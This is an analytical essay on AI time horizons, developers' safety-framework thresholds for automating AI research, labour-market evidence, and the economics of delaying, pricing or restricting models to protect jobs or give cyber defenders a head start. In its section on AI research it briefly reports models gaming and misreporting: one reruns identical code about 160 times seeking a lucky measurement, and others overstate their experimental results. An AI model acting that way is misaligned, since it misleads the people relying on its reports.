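METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and runs models on the same tasks. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon would complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

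The measure is based on the assumption that work which takes people longer is also harder for models. The Center for AI Safety tested this on the Remote Labor Index, where models did no worse on longer projects and, if anything, slightly better. They failed at some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a video game, but took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. A long time horizon in software is therefore weak evidence about other jobs. A model that succeeds half the time would also be too unreliable to replace someone whose mistakes are expensive, unless checking the work is much cheaper than doing it.

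### AI research, the job that safety frameworks watch

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which protections. Frameworks cover the automation of one kind of work, AI research, because it could make progress too fast for anyone to control. If a model speeds up the development of better models, those models could speed it up further. The effect on researchers' jobs has little to do with why frameworks cover it.

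Under an earlier version of its framework, Anthropic watched for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Since February 2026, it has instead watched for a model that can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerates progress, roughly enough to fit two years of progress into one. This threshold is much higher, since a model that could do the work of every junior researcher might still not double the pace.

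Anthropic concluded in April that Mythos Preview did not cross the new threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Recent models beat the best human results on its automated tests, so the company relied mainly on its experience of using the model. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Staff considered it weak at managing vague, week-long tasks, checking its own work and understanding the organisation's priorities. In one case the model ran about 160 further experiments, mostly repeating identical code in search of a lucky measurement.

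Anthropic's technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company calculated that this would not be enough to double overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It thought doubling progress would require a productivity gain about ten times larger.

Outside testers gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, work they estimated would take an experienced engineer several days to a week. Opus 4.6 found two of the five. But the task had a clear goal and quick feedback, which many research problems lack.

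One piece of evidence suggested otherwise. Anthropic's own index of model capability had been rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company placed the start of the change. After interviewing its human researchers, Anthropic attributed the faster rise to their discoveries. It gave some of the details to outside reviewers but did not make them public, so this is the hardest part of its argument to check.

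Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5 in June. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the assessment "mostly a vibe check", but quotes METR's judgement that the model was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks". He also points out that Anthropic judged the model well short of its threshold, yet considered it good enough at AI research to limit how much it would help competitors. Anthropic had planned to weaken Fable's answers about building frontier models, in an estimated 0.03% of traffic, without telling users. After protests, it reversed this within 48 hours and now handles such requests as openly as those about cybersecurity.

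Google DeepMind has also found that AI can do much of the work without greatly speeding up overall progress. In October 2026 the lab reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October report is stronger evidence because it rests on measurements, though they may already have been out of date.

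Two other studies from October tested parts of a researcher's job that are harder to automate than writing code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested judgement about which experiments to run. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used the computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

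Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but had already been exposed to the method. Models may be better at choosing experiments within a given problem than at inventing a method. However, the studies used different models, and Opus 5.5 is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

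### Employers and workers in autumn 2026

Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses used AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Many of these businesses may use it without replacing anyone. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%.

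Better models do not automatically lead to more use. In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar compared models' improvement on GDPval with the growth in their use by business customers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 across 19 kinds of department, so improvement on GDPval accounts for only about 12% of the variation in growth. Price, habit, company rules and the difficulty of fitting a model into existing work could explain some of the rest.

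Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that US companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers ordinarily lay off well over a million people a month. Goldman saw AI hurting employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimated that data-centre construction had added 319,000 jobs above the previous trend, though a graphic designer who loses work cannot easily become an electrician.

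The companies' explanations are weak evidence of what caused the layoffs. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient, while one that has replaced people with AI may keep quiet to avoid bad publicity. Some companies cut staff to pay for AI equipment, which eliminates jobs even if no model takes over the work. Layoffs also often have several causes. Frazier (2024), in *AI Will Displace American Workers*, attributed more than 10,000 layoffs in the video-game industry in 2023 partly to AI, but accepted that nobody could establish whether AI was the main cause.

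A count of layoffs misses people whom companies never hire and freelancers whose clients stop sending work. Entry-level postings on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market, according to Huxiu. Beginners may therefore be hurt before established workers are. Other freelancers gained. OpenAI's November study with Upwork, *Work at the Frontier*, found larger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects. Both companies profit from presenting AI as an opportunity, but the finding is plausible because someone has to set up and supervise these systems.

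National figures did not show mass replacement. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) put US unemployment at 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000. Output per hour should have jumped if companies were producing as much with far fewer people, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics put it 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. But national averages can hide large losses in small occupations, and unemployment figures leave out people who have stopped looking for work.

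Workers' share of income gives more reason for concern. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, the International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Replacing workers with AI would lower the share, but the figure alone can't show that this is the cause, because higher profits from selling chips and computing power would also lower it, even if no customer used them to replace anyone.

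### No threshold for lost jobs

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to set a threshold for job losses in the wider economy. Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned behaviour and for automated research in fields such as AI, energy and weapons. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment.

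The definition of catastrophic harm that Anthropic uses for legal compliance might cover unemployment if read broadly. It includes large-scale harm such as financial damage of at least $1 billion, for example, which equals a year's lost pay for 20,000 people who each earned $50,000. However, people do not usually call it damage when a customer lawfully switches to a cheaper supplier, and Anthropic did not assess job losses among the model's catastrophic risks.

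Companies are not the only ones to omit job loss. Frazier pointed out that NIST left it out of the 12 risks of generative AI it listed in 2024. The risk-management profile by Barrett and colleagues includes it as one risk for developers to consider, but doesn't set a level at which they should hold a model back. OpenAI said in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. In the same announcement, it presented the model's better performance at professional work as a reason to buy it.

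## Restricting a model to protect jobs

Suppose a company builds a model that nobody can misuse and that always does what its owners want. The model can also do most office work for a quarter of what employers now pay people to do it. Since there is no risk of misuse or loss of control, any reason to hold the model back would have to be its effect on workers.

Many people would say there is no reason to restrict a model just to protect jobs. A small charity that could never afford a bookkeeper could use the model to keep its books, and insurance, legal help and public services would cost less. Governments don't usually stop people from selling a cheaper way to do honest work. But many households live on office wages, and people who lose those wages at the same time may not find other work.

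No developer appears to have withheld a finished model to protect jobs. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) write in *Price of Intelligence* that OpenAI and Anthropic claim to have deployed their more advanced models cautiously, partly to give the labour market time to adjust. Lehr and Restrepo don't name a model that either company held back for that reason.

### The argument from speed

The most plausible argument for restricting the imagined model is about how fast people would lose their jobs:

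1. Releasing the model would displace many workers quickly.
2. Quick displacement does more harm than slow displacement.
3. Restricting the model would slow displacement.
4. No better remedy would be ready in time.

These premises support a delay but not a permanent ban, because they imply that losing office jobs is acceptable if it happens slowly enough. Someone might think that paid work is valuable in itself, or that workers will lose their political influence once employers no longer need them. Either view is a reason to keep the model off the market permanently, even if displaced workers are compensated.

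### How quickly employers would switch

Employers may be slow to adopt a model even if it can do the work. *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said at a Harvard event in September that companies have to reorganise their data and give a model the right background information before it becomes productive, and that they pay for this before they see much gain. He also said Anthropic's usage data looked more like AI making skilled people more productive than replacing them. But he was describing models that depend heavily on good instructions from people. The imagined model would need less help, so employers could switch to it faster.

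Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that slow adoption of AI protects workers for long. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Fortune (2026) covered in January, predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, by the newsletter writer saanyaojha, summarises his argument that cautious companies will delay the effects somewhat, but start-ups will either help them adopt AI or replace them. Clerks at a slow-moving insurer, for example, might keep their jobs for a while, then all lose them at once when a competitor with hardly any staff puts the insurer out of business.

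Cheaper office work would also lead customers to buy more of it. In Lehr and Restrepo's simulations, AI does between one and four times as much of an occupation's work as people did before. But growing demand protects office workers only if some of the extra work still needs a person, and a model that can do most office work would do most of the extra work too.

### Why speed might matter

If a company lays off 50 clerks, other employers nearby may have 50 vacancies. If it lays off 1,000 in the same month, the clerks compete with each other for those vacancies, stay out of work longer and accept worse jobs. When change is slower, the company can make some of the cuts by not replacing clerks who retire, and students have time to choose another career.

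*Inefficient Automation* (Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, 2024) gives a further reason to think that employers automate too fast. In its economic model, displaced workers take a long time to move into new occupations and can't borrow much while they do. Automation cuts their income immediately, while many of the gains to the economy come later. Because the workers can't borrow enough against their future earnings to cover the loss, they have to spend less on food and housing, so a dollar this year is worth far more to them than a dollar in five years.

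Employers weigh the cost of automating now against later savings, discounted at the market interest rate, which reflects the choices of people who can save and borrow. They have no reason to consider displaced workers who can't borrow, so they automate sooner than would be efficient. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that a government that can't support displaced workers well enough should slow automation down, even if it doesn't aim to reduce inequality. This reason disappears once the workers have moved to other occupations. In their calculations, slowing automation had substantial benefits even alongside generous social insurance.

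Beraja and Zorzi's work is good support for the premise that displacing workers quickly does extra harm. It is weaker support for withholding a model, because they studied a government tax on automation across an economy, and one developer has much less influence over the pace of automation.

Slow displacement also harms workers. Young people may train for an occupation that is already disappearing, and older workers may stay in it while their pay declines. A sudden shock is worse for workers looking for jobs, but it may make governments more willing to help them. When the pandemic put millions of Americans out of work within weeks in spring 2020, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. People who lose their jobs a few at a time rarely get comparable help.

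### A thousand clerks

An invented example shows how the costs and benefits of a slower release might compare. A company employs 1,000 clerks at $4,000 a month each. A model can do each clerk's work for $1,000 a month, so every replacement saves the company $3,000 a month.

If the company replaces all the clerks at once, each takes 10 months to find a new job and loses $40,000, for a total of $40 million. If the developer instead limits supply so that the company can replace only 50 clerks a month, the replacement takes 20 months. Fewer clerks then compete for each vacancy, so each finds work in 4 months, and their total loss falls by $24 million to $16 million.

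Meanwhile, the company keeps paying clerks for work the model could do more cheaply. The first 50 clerks leave with no delay, the next 50 a month later, and the last 50 after 19 months. The delays add up to 50 × (0 + 1 + … + 19) = 9,500 months of clerks' work. At $3,000 a month, the company forgoes $28.5 million in savings, $4.5 million more than the clerks gain.

Other schedules give different results. The table includes a faster one, assuming clerks would then look for work for 6 months, and one in which the developer withholds the model for 20 months and then releases it without limits.

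| Schedule | Clerks' lost pay | Savings forgone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | $40m | $0 | $40m |
| 100 a month for 10 months | $24m | $13.5m | $37.5m |
| 50 a month for 20 months | $16m | $28.5m | $44.5m |
| Nothing for 20 months, then all at once | $40m | $60m | $100m |

If a dollar counts the same whoever loses it, the 10-month phase-in is better than immediate replacement, but the 20-month one is worse. The first few months of delay greatly ease the competition for vacancies, and they cost little because the company is already replacing many clerks. Each further month costs more and eases the competition less.

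The 20-month phase-in is also justified with only a small preference for the clerks, if a dollar lost by a clerk counts for at least about 1.19 times as much as a dollar of savings. There is good reason to use a weight at least that high when workers can't borrow, as in Beraja and Zorzi, since someone who goes ten months without pay may lose a home. But if competition makes the company lower its prices, some of the savings lost to the phase-in would have gone to customers who are poorer than the clerks, rather than to shareholders.

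The model's price matters too. At $2,000 a month instead of $1,000, the 20-month phase-in would forgo only $19 million and would be worthwhile without giving workers any special weight. Delaying a very cheap model therefore forgoes the most money, though employers would also adopt it fastest.

The example leaves out lower pay in the clerks' next jobs, damage to their health, and the effect on local shops when many customers lose their income. Including these would strengthen the case for phasing. The assumed search times, which a developer would have to guess in advance, matter even more.

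### What a socially minded company should charge

A developer can raise a model's price instead of withholding it, so that employers replace fewer people. Nils Lehr of the International Monetary Fund and Pascual Restrepo of Yale University worked out what price a company should set if it cares about more than profit. Restrepo is also a member of Anthropic's economic advisory council. Lehr and Restrepo assume that one company controls an AI whose work buyers can't tell from a person's, and they set aside catastrophic risks. These assumptions are close to those of the thought experiment.

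A company that wants only profit should follow Lerner's rule, a standard result in economics:

(*P* − *C*) / *P* = 1 / *ε*

Here *P* is the price, *C* is the cost of supplying one more unit of work, and *ε* is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. If *ε* is 3 and the AI costs $1,000 a month to run, the company should charge $1,500.

Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 in this rule with a number, *M*, that depends on the company's aims:

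(*P* − *C*) / *P* = *M* / *ε*, where *M* = 1 − *μ* + *μD* + *λS*

The weight *μ* is how much the company values other people's welfare compared with its own profit. Subtracting it lowers the price, because when the price is above cost, buyers gain more from additional AI sales than the company loses. If *μ* is 0.5 and the company has no other concerns, *M* is 0.5 and the price in the example falls to $1,200.

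*D* adjusts the price for who loses income. It is positive if the AI competes mainly with people from poor households, which raises the price, and negative if it competes mainly with people from rich ones. *S* measures how much the AI disrupts wages, and *λ* is the weight the company gives to avoiding that disruption. *S* counts each loss as a share of the worker's previous earnings, so it raises the price most for AI that competes with low-paid workers.

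Both *D* and *S* shrink as the AI does more of the work. If AI is already widespread, a 1% increase in the company's supply adds a lot of work and benefits buyers greatly. But it lowers the affected wages by at most a third of 1% when the counterpart of *ε* for the whole occupation is 3. *D* and *S* also shrink as workers leave for other occupations and have less to lose. This is a reason to start with a high price and reduce it later. However, the company also faces less human competition as workers leave, which lets it charge more, so the price could move in either direction.

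### The US scenarios

Lehr and Restrepo applied the formulas to 525 US occupations, using census survey data from 2017 to 2021. For each occupation, they imagined an AI that could do the work at half the cost of a person. They assumed that 4% of workers leave the occupation each year.

The table gives the markup, meaning how far price exceeds cost, and the launch price as a share of the wage before AI for five kinds of company. A profit maximiser has no social aims. A "utilitarian" company will give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the economy, whoever receives it, and a "welfarist" one does the same but gives more weight to poorer households. A "conservative" company cares about profit and stable wages, and will give up $1 of profit to raise the average displaced worker's wages by $2. The fifth company has all of these aims.

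| Company | Markup at launch | Launch price, share of old wage | Markup in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit maximiser | 32% | 66% | 50% |
| Utilitarian | 15% | 58% | 20% |
| Welfarist | 14–15% | 57–58% | 20% |
| Conservative | Above 32%, highest for low-paid jobs | Above 66% | 50% |
| All aims together | 33% for low-paid jobs, 15% for high-paid | 67% and 58% | 20% |

The welfarist company therefore charges less than half the profit maximiser's markup at launch, while the conservative one charges more than the profit maximiser. Workers in this model sell the same thing as the AI, so those who stay in the occupation have to accept the AI's price. Their wages fall by about 34% if the company maximises profit and by over 42% if it is utilitarian, because a company that tries to benefit everyone sells more AI.

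Concern for poor households raises the welfarist company's markup on AI that replaces the lowest-paid workers by only 0.1 percentage points. The lowest-paid workers do not always live in poor households. Cashiers' households, for example, are spread over much of the income range and are at the 42nd percentile on average. Many of the poorest households also have no earnings to lose. When Lehr and Restrepo used weights ten times as progressive as those implied by US taxes, markups for the lowest-paid occupations rose by about one percentage point.

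They conclude that AI companies with a lot of market power should mostly avoid using it. Charging a high price to protect workers makes sense only in the very short run, if at all. This means that overall welfare is a reason to sell the imagined model cheaply, and only a separate concern for stability is a reason to hold it back.

This conclusion depends partly on what the analysis leaves out. Its workers earn less or change occupation, but none of them go ten months without a wage, as happens to the clerks. The analysis also treats an extra dollar as equally valuable to a household in good years and bad ones. That removes the borrowing problem behind Beraja and Zorzi's result, which is probably a large part of why the two papers' recommendations differ. Lehr and Restrepo also assume that the AI is productive enough for every company to deploy some of it, so their scenarios exclude a company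 that might prefer to sell none because it cares enough about stability.

The assumed rate of adjustment also suggests that short delays would do little to protect jobs. If 4% of the remaining workers left the occupation each year, half of the original workers would still be in it after about 17 years. Anthropic released Fable 5 two months after announcing Mythos Preview. During a delay of that length, less than 1% of the workers would leave.

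### Whether a restriction would protect anyone

Limiting who can use the model doesn't necessarily slow job losses. If the developer supplies it only to a few large companies, they can cut their prices and take customers from competitors, whose clerks then lose their jobs. A developer that keeps the model to itself could sell bookkeeping or claims handling directly. The clerks would be no better off, and one company would collect all the profit. To protect jobs, the developer has to limit how much office work the model does for anyone, including the developer.

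A developer could cap the total amount of work its model does, open the model to one occupation at a time, or forbid customers to replace existing staff with it. Customers could get around the last rule by leaving vacancies unfilled. Subject filters would sacrifice much more usefulness here than in cybersecurity, because a filter against office work would block much of what people pay for. If another developer sells an equivalent model, a strict limit by one company may protect few jobs.

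### Whether holding back stores up a larger shock

OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition to very capable AI would be better than a sudden one. If developers released successive models as they built them, people could learn the benefits and drawbacks from experience, governments could write rules, and the economy could adapt. On this view, withholding models to protect workers is a mistake, because the models keep improving in private and workers eventually face a much more capable one without having used the versions in between.

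OpenAI earned money by releasing models, so it had a commercial interest in this argument, but the danger is real. McCrory said that the range of tasks models can complete on their own doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, a 20-month delay would skip three to five doublings. Employers who would have automated filing one year and correspondence the next might automate both in the same month. The last row of the clerks' table shows another drawback. The company forgoes $60 million, and the clerks still lose as much as they would have without the delay.

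That row assumes that the clerks do nothing with the 20 months. If the developer announced a release date, some clerks would retrain or find other jobs while still being paid, and employers would stop hiring people into work that was about to disappear. A secret delay has neither benefit. But workers may not believe an announcement, and those with the best prospects elsewhere are likely to leave first.

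Experience since 2023 gives OpenAI's argument only partial support. The public has been able to use a series of increasingly capable models, which has certainly given governments warning, but warning doesn't ensure that they prepare. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei was still calling on people to activate a "slow and rickety policy apparatus". People also change occupations much more slowly than developers release models, so workers can see a gradual transition happening and still fall behind.

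In 2023, OpenAI wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment might shift, and it included social and economic disruption among the harms that could make it change its approach. Its argument is also mainly against withholding a model and then releasing it all at once. Raising a limit on supply every month and starting with a high price that later falls are both kinds of gradual deployment. The argument therefore gives a developer who wants to protect workers a good reason to choose one of these methods instead of keeping the model secret.

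### Taxes, insurance and retraining

Another objection is that governments could let everyone use the model and help the people it displaces. In the clerks' example, the company gains $28.5 million by replacing everyone at once instead of over 20 months, and the clerks lose $24 million. If the company had to pay that $24 million to the clerks, the clerks would be as well off as with the phase-in, and the company would still be $4.5 million ahead.

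Compensating the clerks for losing the 10-month schedule would take $16 million, but the company would gain only $13.5 million by going faster, so the gain wouldn't cover the compensation. A short phase-in saves more than it costs because clerks spend less time competing for the same vacancies. Compensation can replace their lost pay, but not the months they could have spent working. The case for restriction is strongest where displacement is so sudden that it wastes a lot of working time in this way.

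Anthropic proposed several forms of help in June 2026, including capital accounts, wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger social safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Amodei also mentioned incentives for companies to keep their staff and improvements to unemployment insurance, according to 6abc's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*. He described these as ways through "a bumpy but relatively usual transition", but warned that employment might not recover by itself as it had after earlier inventions.

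These measures deal with different losses. Unemployment insurance supports people while they look for work. Wage insurance helps those whose new job pays less. If a clerk who earned $4,000 a month now earns $3,000, insurance that covers half the difference pays $500 a month. Capital accounts give people investments of their own, which would matter most if workers permanently received a smaller share of national income. McCrory described an extreme scenario in which that share falls from 60% to about 45%.

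Retraining is a good remedy when a machine takes over one occupation and others still need people. It is much less promising as a response to the imagined model, which can do most office work. A payroll clerk who retrains as a paralegal might find that the model already does that job too. Retraining for care work or a skilled trade would be safer, but it takes longer, and many people would be unwilling or unable to do it.

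McCrory suggested a "token tax" on the use of AI models to discourage companies from automating too much, comparing it to taxes on carbon and tobacco. If the government charged $1,000 a month for each clerk replaced, the company in the example would still save $2,000 a month on each and would replace them all. The tax would raise $1 million a month, enough to cover the clerks' entire $40 million loss in 40 months, and the government could borrow to pay them sooner. A tax above $3,000 would save the jobs but raise no money, so a government has to choose between protecting the clerks' jobs and funding their compensation.

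Lehr and Restrepo oppose such taxes where a few companies control AI. These companies already keep prices above cost, which protects workers at customers' expense. A tax would raise prices further and prevent sales that would have greatly benefited buyers, while protecting workers only a little more. In a competitive market, a small tax mostly prevents sales that were barely worth making. Lehr and Restrepo found that competition among AI suppliers makes distribution and stability matter more relative to wider access, so their objection is weaker if several developers compete to sell similar models.

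The remaining difficulty is that a model could displace people in the months a legislature spends debating how to insure them. Axios quotes Amodei as writing that policy, "and especially legislation", moves very slowly. But a restriction that binds every developer may need legislation too, and a legislature that could pass it could pass an insurance scheme instead. A single company can restrict its own model immediately, though with much less effect. Governments may still be able to restrict a model more quickly than they can pay people. The US government used export controls to interrupt access to Anthropic's models in 2026, whereas new benefits generally need money from Congress.

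A temporary restriction is therefore easiest to defend when it gains time for a specific programme with a start date. Without one, workers may be no better prepared when the restriction ends. Better insurance also reduces the need for restriction. Lehr and Restrepo found that a more progressive tax system gives companies less reason to hold back, because workers who lose wages keep more of their income. The main evidence against relying on insurance alone is Beraja and Zorzi's finding that slowing automation still helps when insurance is generous.

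People who want the AI safety field to give jobs more attention don't necessarily want models withheld. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues that the field has focused too narrowly on harmful content, manipulation and catastrophic risks. It recommends support for workers during the transition, and collective licensing to pay people whose work is used to train models. It also criticises developers for keeping models closed, which it compares to rent-seeking, or profiting from control of a resource without creating more value. A company that withheld a model in the name of workers could strengthen that control.

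### Amodei's remarks in December 2026

In June, Amodei treated dangerous models and lost jobs as separate problems. He argued that government should be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks, and he proposed insurance and other economic policies to help displaced workers. In early December, he reportedly connected jobs with the pace of deployment.

EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) reported on 7 December that, according to Amodei, employment risks could affect when AI systems are introduced in the United States. The Chinese financial news service Gelonghui went further in *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026), reporting that deployment might need to slow because of the risk to jobs. Neither outlet quoted Amodei's remark on jobs or named an interview. Both reported it alongside Amodei's opposition to a pause by the US industry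 alone, which Amodei had posted on X the night before, so the remark may come from the same post.

EconoTimes' version could be a prediction that public anger or new laws will slow companies down, while Gelonghui's sounds more like advice that they should slow down. Neither report mentions how much slower deployment should be, which jobs are at risk or who should decide.

Slower deployment is also different from a pause in development, which Amodei supported for reasons other than protecting jobs. International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes his support for a verifiable global pause that included China. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that the pause would give more time for research on safety and alignment, meaning how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Anthropic's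 own recent delay also had reasons other than jobs. The company postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to protect its weights from theft and improve alignment, according to Yang (2026) in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*.

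## Holding a model back to gain time against misuse

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in order to give defenders a head start, meaning time with a capability before attackers can get an equivalent. For this to justify holding a model back, four things have to be true:

1. The model would let attackers do more harm than they can with the tools they already have.
2. Defenders who get it first can repair weaknesses in the time available.
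3. Attackers can't soon get an equivalent somewhere else.
4. The harm avoided is greater than the benefit the public gives up.

Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits and its success in AISI's simulated attack on a company network are good evidence that it would have helped attackers, at least against badly protected targets. Zhang adds that defenders have to guard every way into a system, while attackers need only one. Zhang also cites an early poll suggesting that experts increasingly expect AI to favour attackers, at least in the short term.

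The other three conditions depend on timing, and a delay can satisfy them for a few months and then stop doing so.

### An example with a rival in month 4

Suppose each month of delay deprives the public of 2 units of benefit and prevents 5 units of harm. After four months, another company releases an equivalent model. Attackers use that model instead, so further delay prevents no more harm.

| Delay | Harm prevented | Benefit forgone | Net result |
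|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 20 | 8 | +12 |
| 8 months | 20 | 16 | +4 |
| 12 months | 20 | 24 | −4 |

The eight-month delay does more good than harm, but releasing the model after four months would have been better. If an equivalent model already exists on the first day, every month of delay loses 2 units.

A developer that can watch its competitors can hold its model back until an equivalent appears, without having to predict when that will happen. If it has to commit to a release date in advance, one more month of delay is worthwhile as long as there is more than a 40% chance that no equivalent exists yet, because 40% of 5 is 2. With a 20% chance of a rival appearing each month, the chance that none exists is 41% after four months and 33% after five, so the developer should choose a five-month delay.

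The example assumes that every attacker can use the rival model. Suppose instead that only well-funded groups can, and that they cause 2 of the 5 units of harm. Holding the original model back then still prevents 3 units a month, more than the 2 units lost by doing so, so the developer should continue even after the rival appears.

### Whom a restriction delays

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model of how a restriction affects different groups. A laboratory has finished a dual-use model, and a planner who cares about everyone's welfare chooses among four policies:

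- controlled access, through the developer's servers or for approved users;
- a "defender-first window", in which chosen defenders get the model for a period before the laboratory publishes the weights;
- immediate publication of the weights with safeguards;
- immediate publication with minimal restrictions.

While the model is restricted, sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies and organised criminal groups can look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, train their own model on its outputs, buy access through an intermediary or download a comparable foreign model. Opportunistic adversaries have few such options, but there are more of these adversaries when access is cheap and easy. The many maintainers and organisations that defend software can also look for substitutes, but many have little money to do so.

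Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate, *λ*. The average wait is then 1/*λ* years, and the chance of still having no substitute after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). The paper's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 13 and 17 months.

At these rates, a sophisticated adversary has a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute after a year, and a defender has a 50% chance. Releasing the model immediately would give it to both, raising the adversary's chance of having the capability by 39 percentage points and the defender's by 50. In this case, restriction holds defenders back more than it does the most dangerous attackers. But opportunistic adversaries might have almost no chance of finding a substitute, so release would raise their chance of having the capability by nearly 100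 points.

Release isn't necessarily better even when sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, because the adversaries may also get more use out of the capability. If defenders find substitutes faster, release adds more to the adversaries' expected capability than to the defenders'. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, it adds 3.7 times as much after a year.

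Commey compares the policies by adding up the benefits of access over time, then subtracting the harm from attacks and a one-time loss for anything irreversible. In a simplified version, publishing the weights becomes better than controlled access once adversaries find substitutes faster than some threshold rate. If opportunistic misuse is bad enough, no such threshold exists, and controlled access is better however quickly sophisticated groups find substitutes.

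Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publication with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, because nobody has measured most of the quantities involved. Narrowing the ranges of the assumptions lowered the share for controlled access to 7.7%, and widening them raised it to 32.3%.

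The ranking also doesn't apply directly to Mythos Preview, because every alternative to controlled access in the paper ends with published weights. Anthropic instead moved from limited access to general availability on its own servers, where it can still monitor users and withdraw the model. It therefore avoids much of the irreversible loss that Commey attributes to release. The paper's distinction between attackers is more useful, since a delay may stop amateurs for a year but a foreign intelligence service for only a week.

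### When the best delay shrinks to zero

Giving defenders a model doesn't protect anyone until they have used it to repair something and put the repair in place. A defender-first window works only if they finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate *μ*, adversaries find substitutes at rate *λ* and the window lasts *τ* years, the chance of success is

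*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

The first part of the formula is the chance that, if the window never closed, defenders would finish before adversaries found a substitute. The second part lowers this chance to account for the window closing. The table applies the formula to rates from Commey's paper, converted into average times.

| Defenders' average time to deploy | Adversaries' average time to find a substitute | 2-month window | 6 months | 1 year | No end date |
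|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 13 months | 32% | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| 5 months | 3 months | 25% | 37% | 38% | 38% |
| 24 months | 13 months | 7% | 18% | 26% | 34% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 6% | 10% | 11% | 11% |

If adversaries need only three months, extending the window from six months to a year achieves almost nothing. Helping defenders deploy repairs faster would do far more. Commey therefore recommends tying the window to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems. The developer should also reconsider if a comparable foreign model appears or the price of using one falls sharply.

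Suppose a window's only benefit is the head start it gives defenders, and every window causes some loss. As adversaries find substitutes faster, the chance that defenders finish first approaches zero, while the loss from a window of a given length stays the same. The best window therefore shrinks towards zero. This generalizes the example above, in which every month of delay lost 2 units once an equivalent existed.

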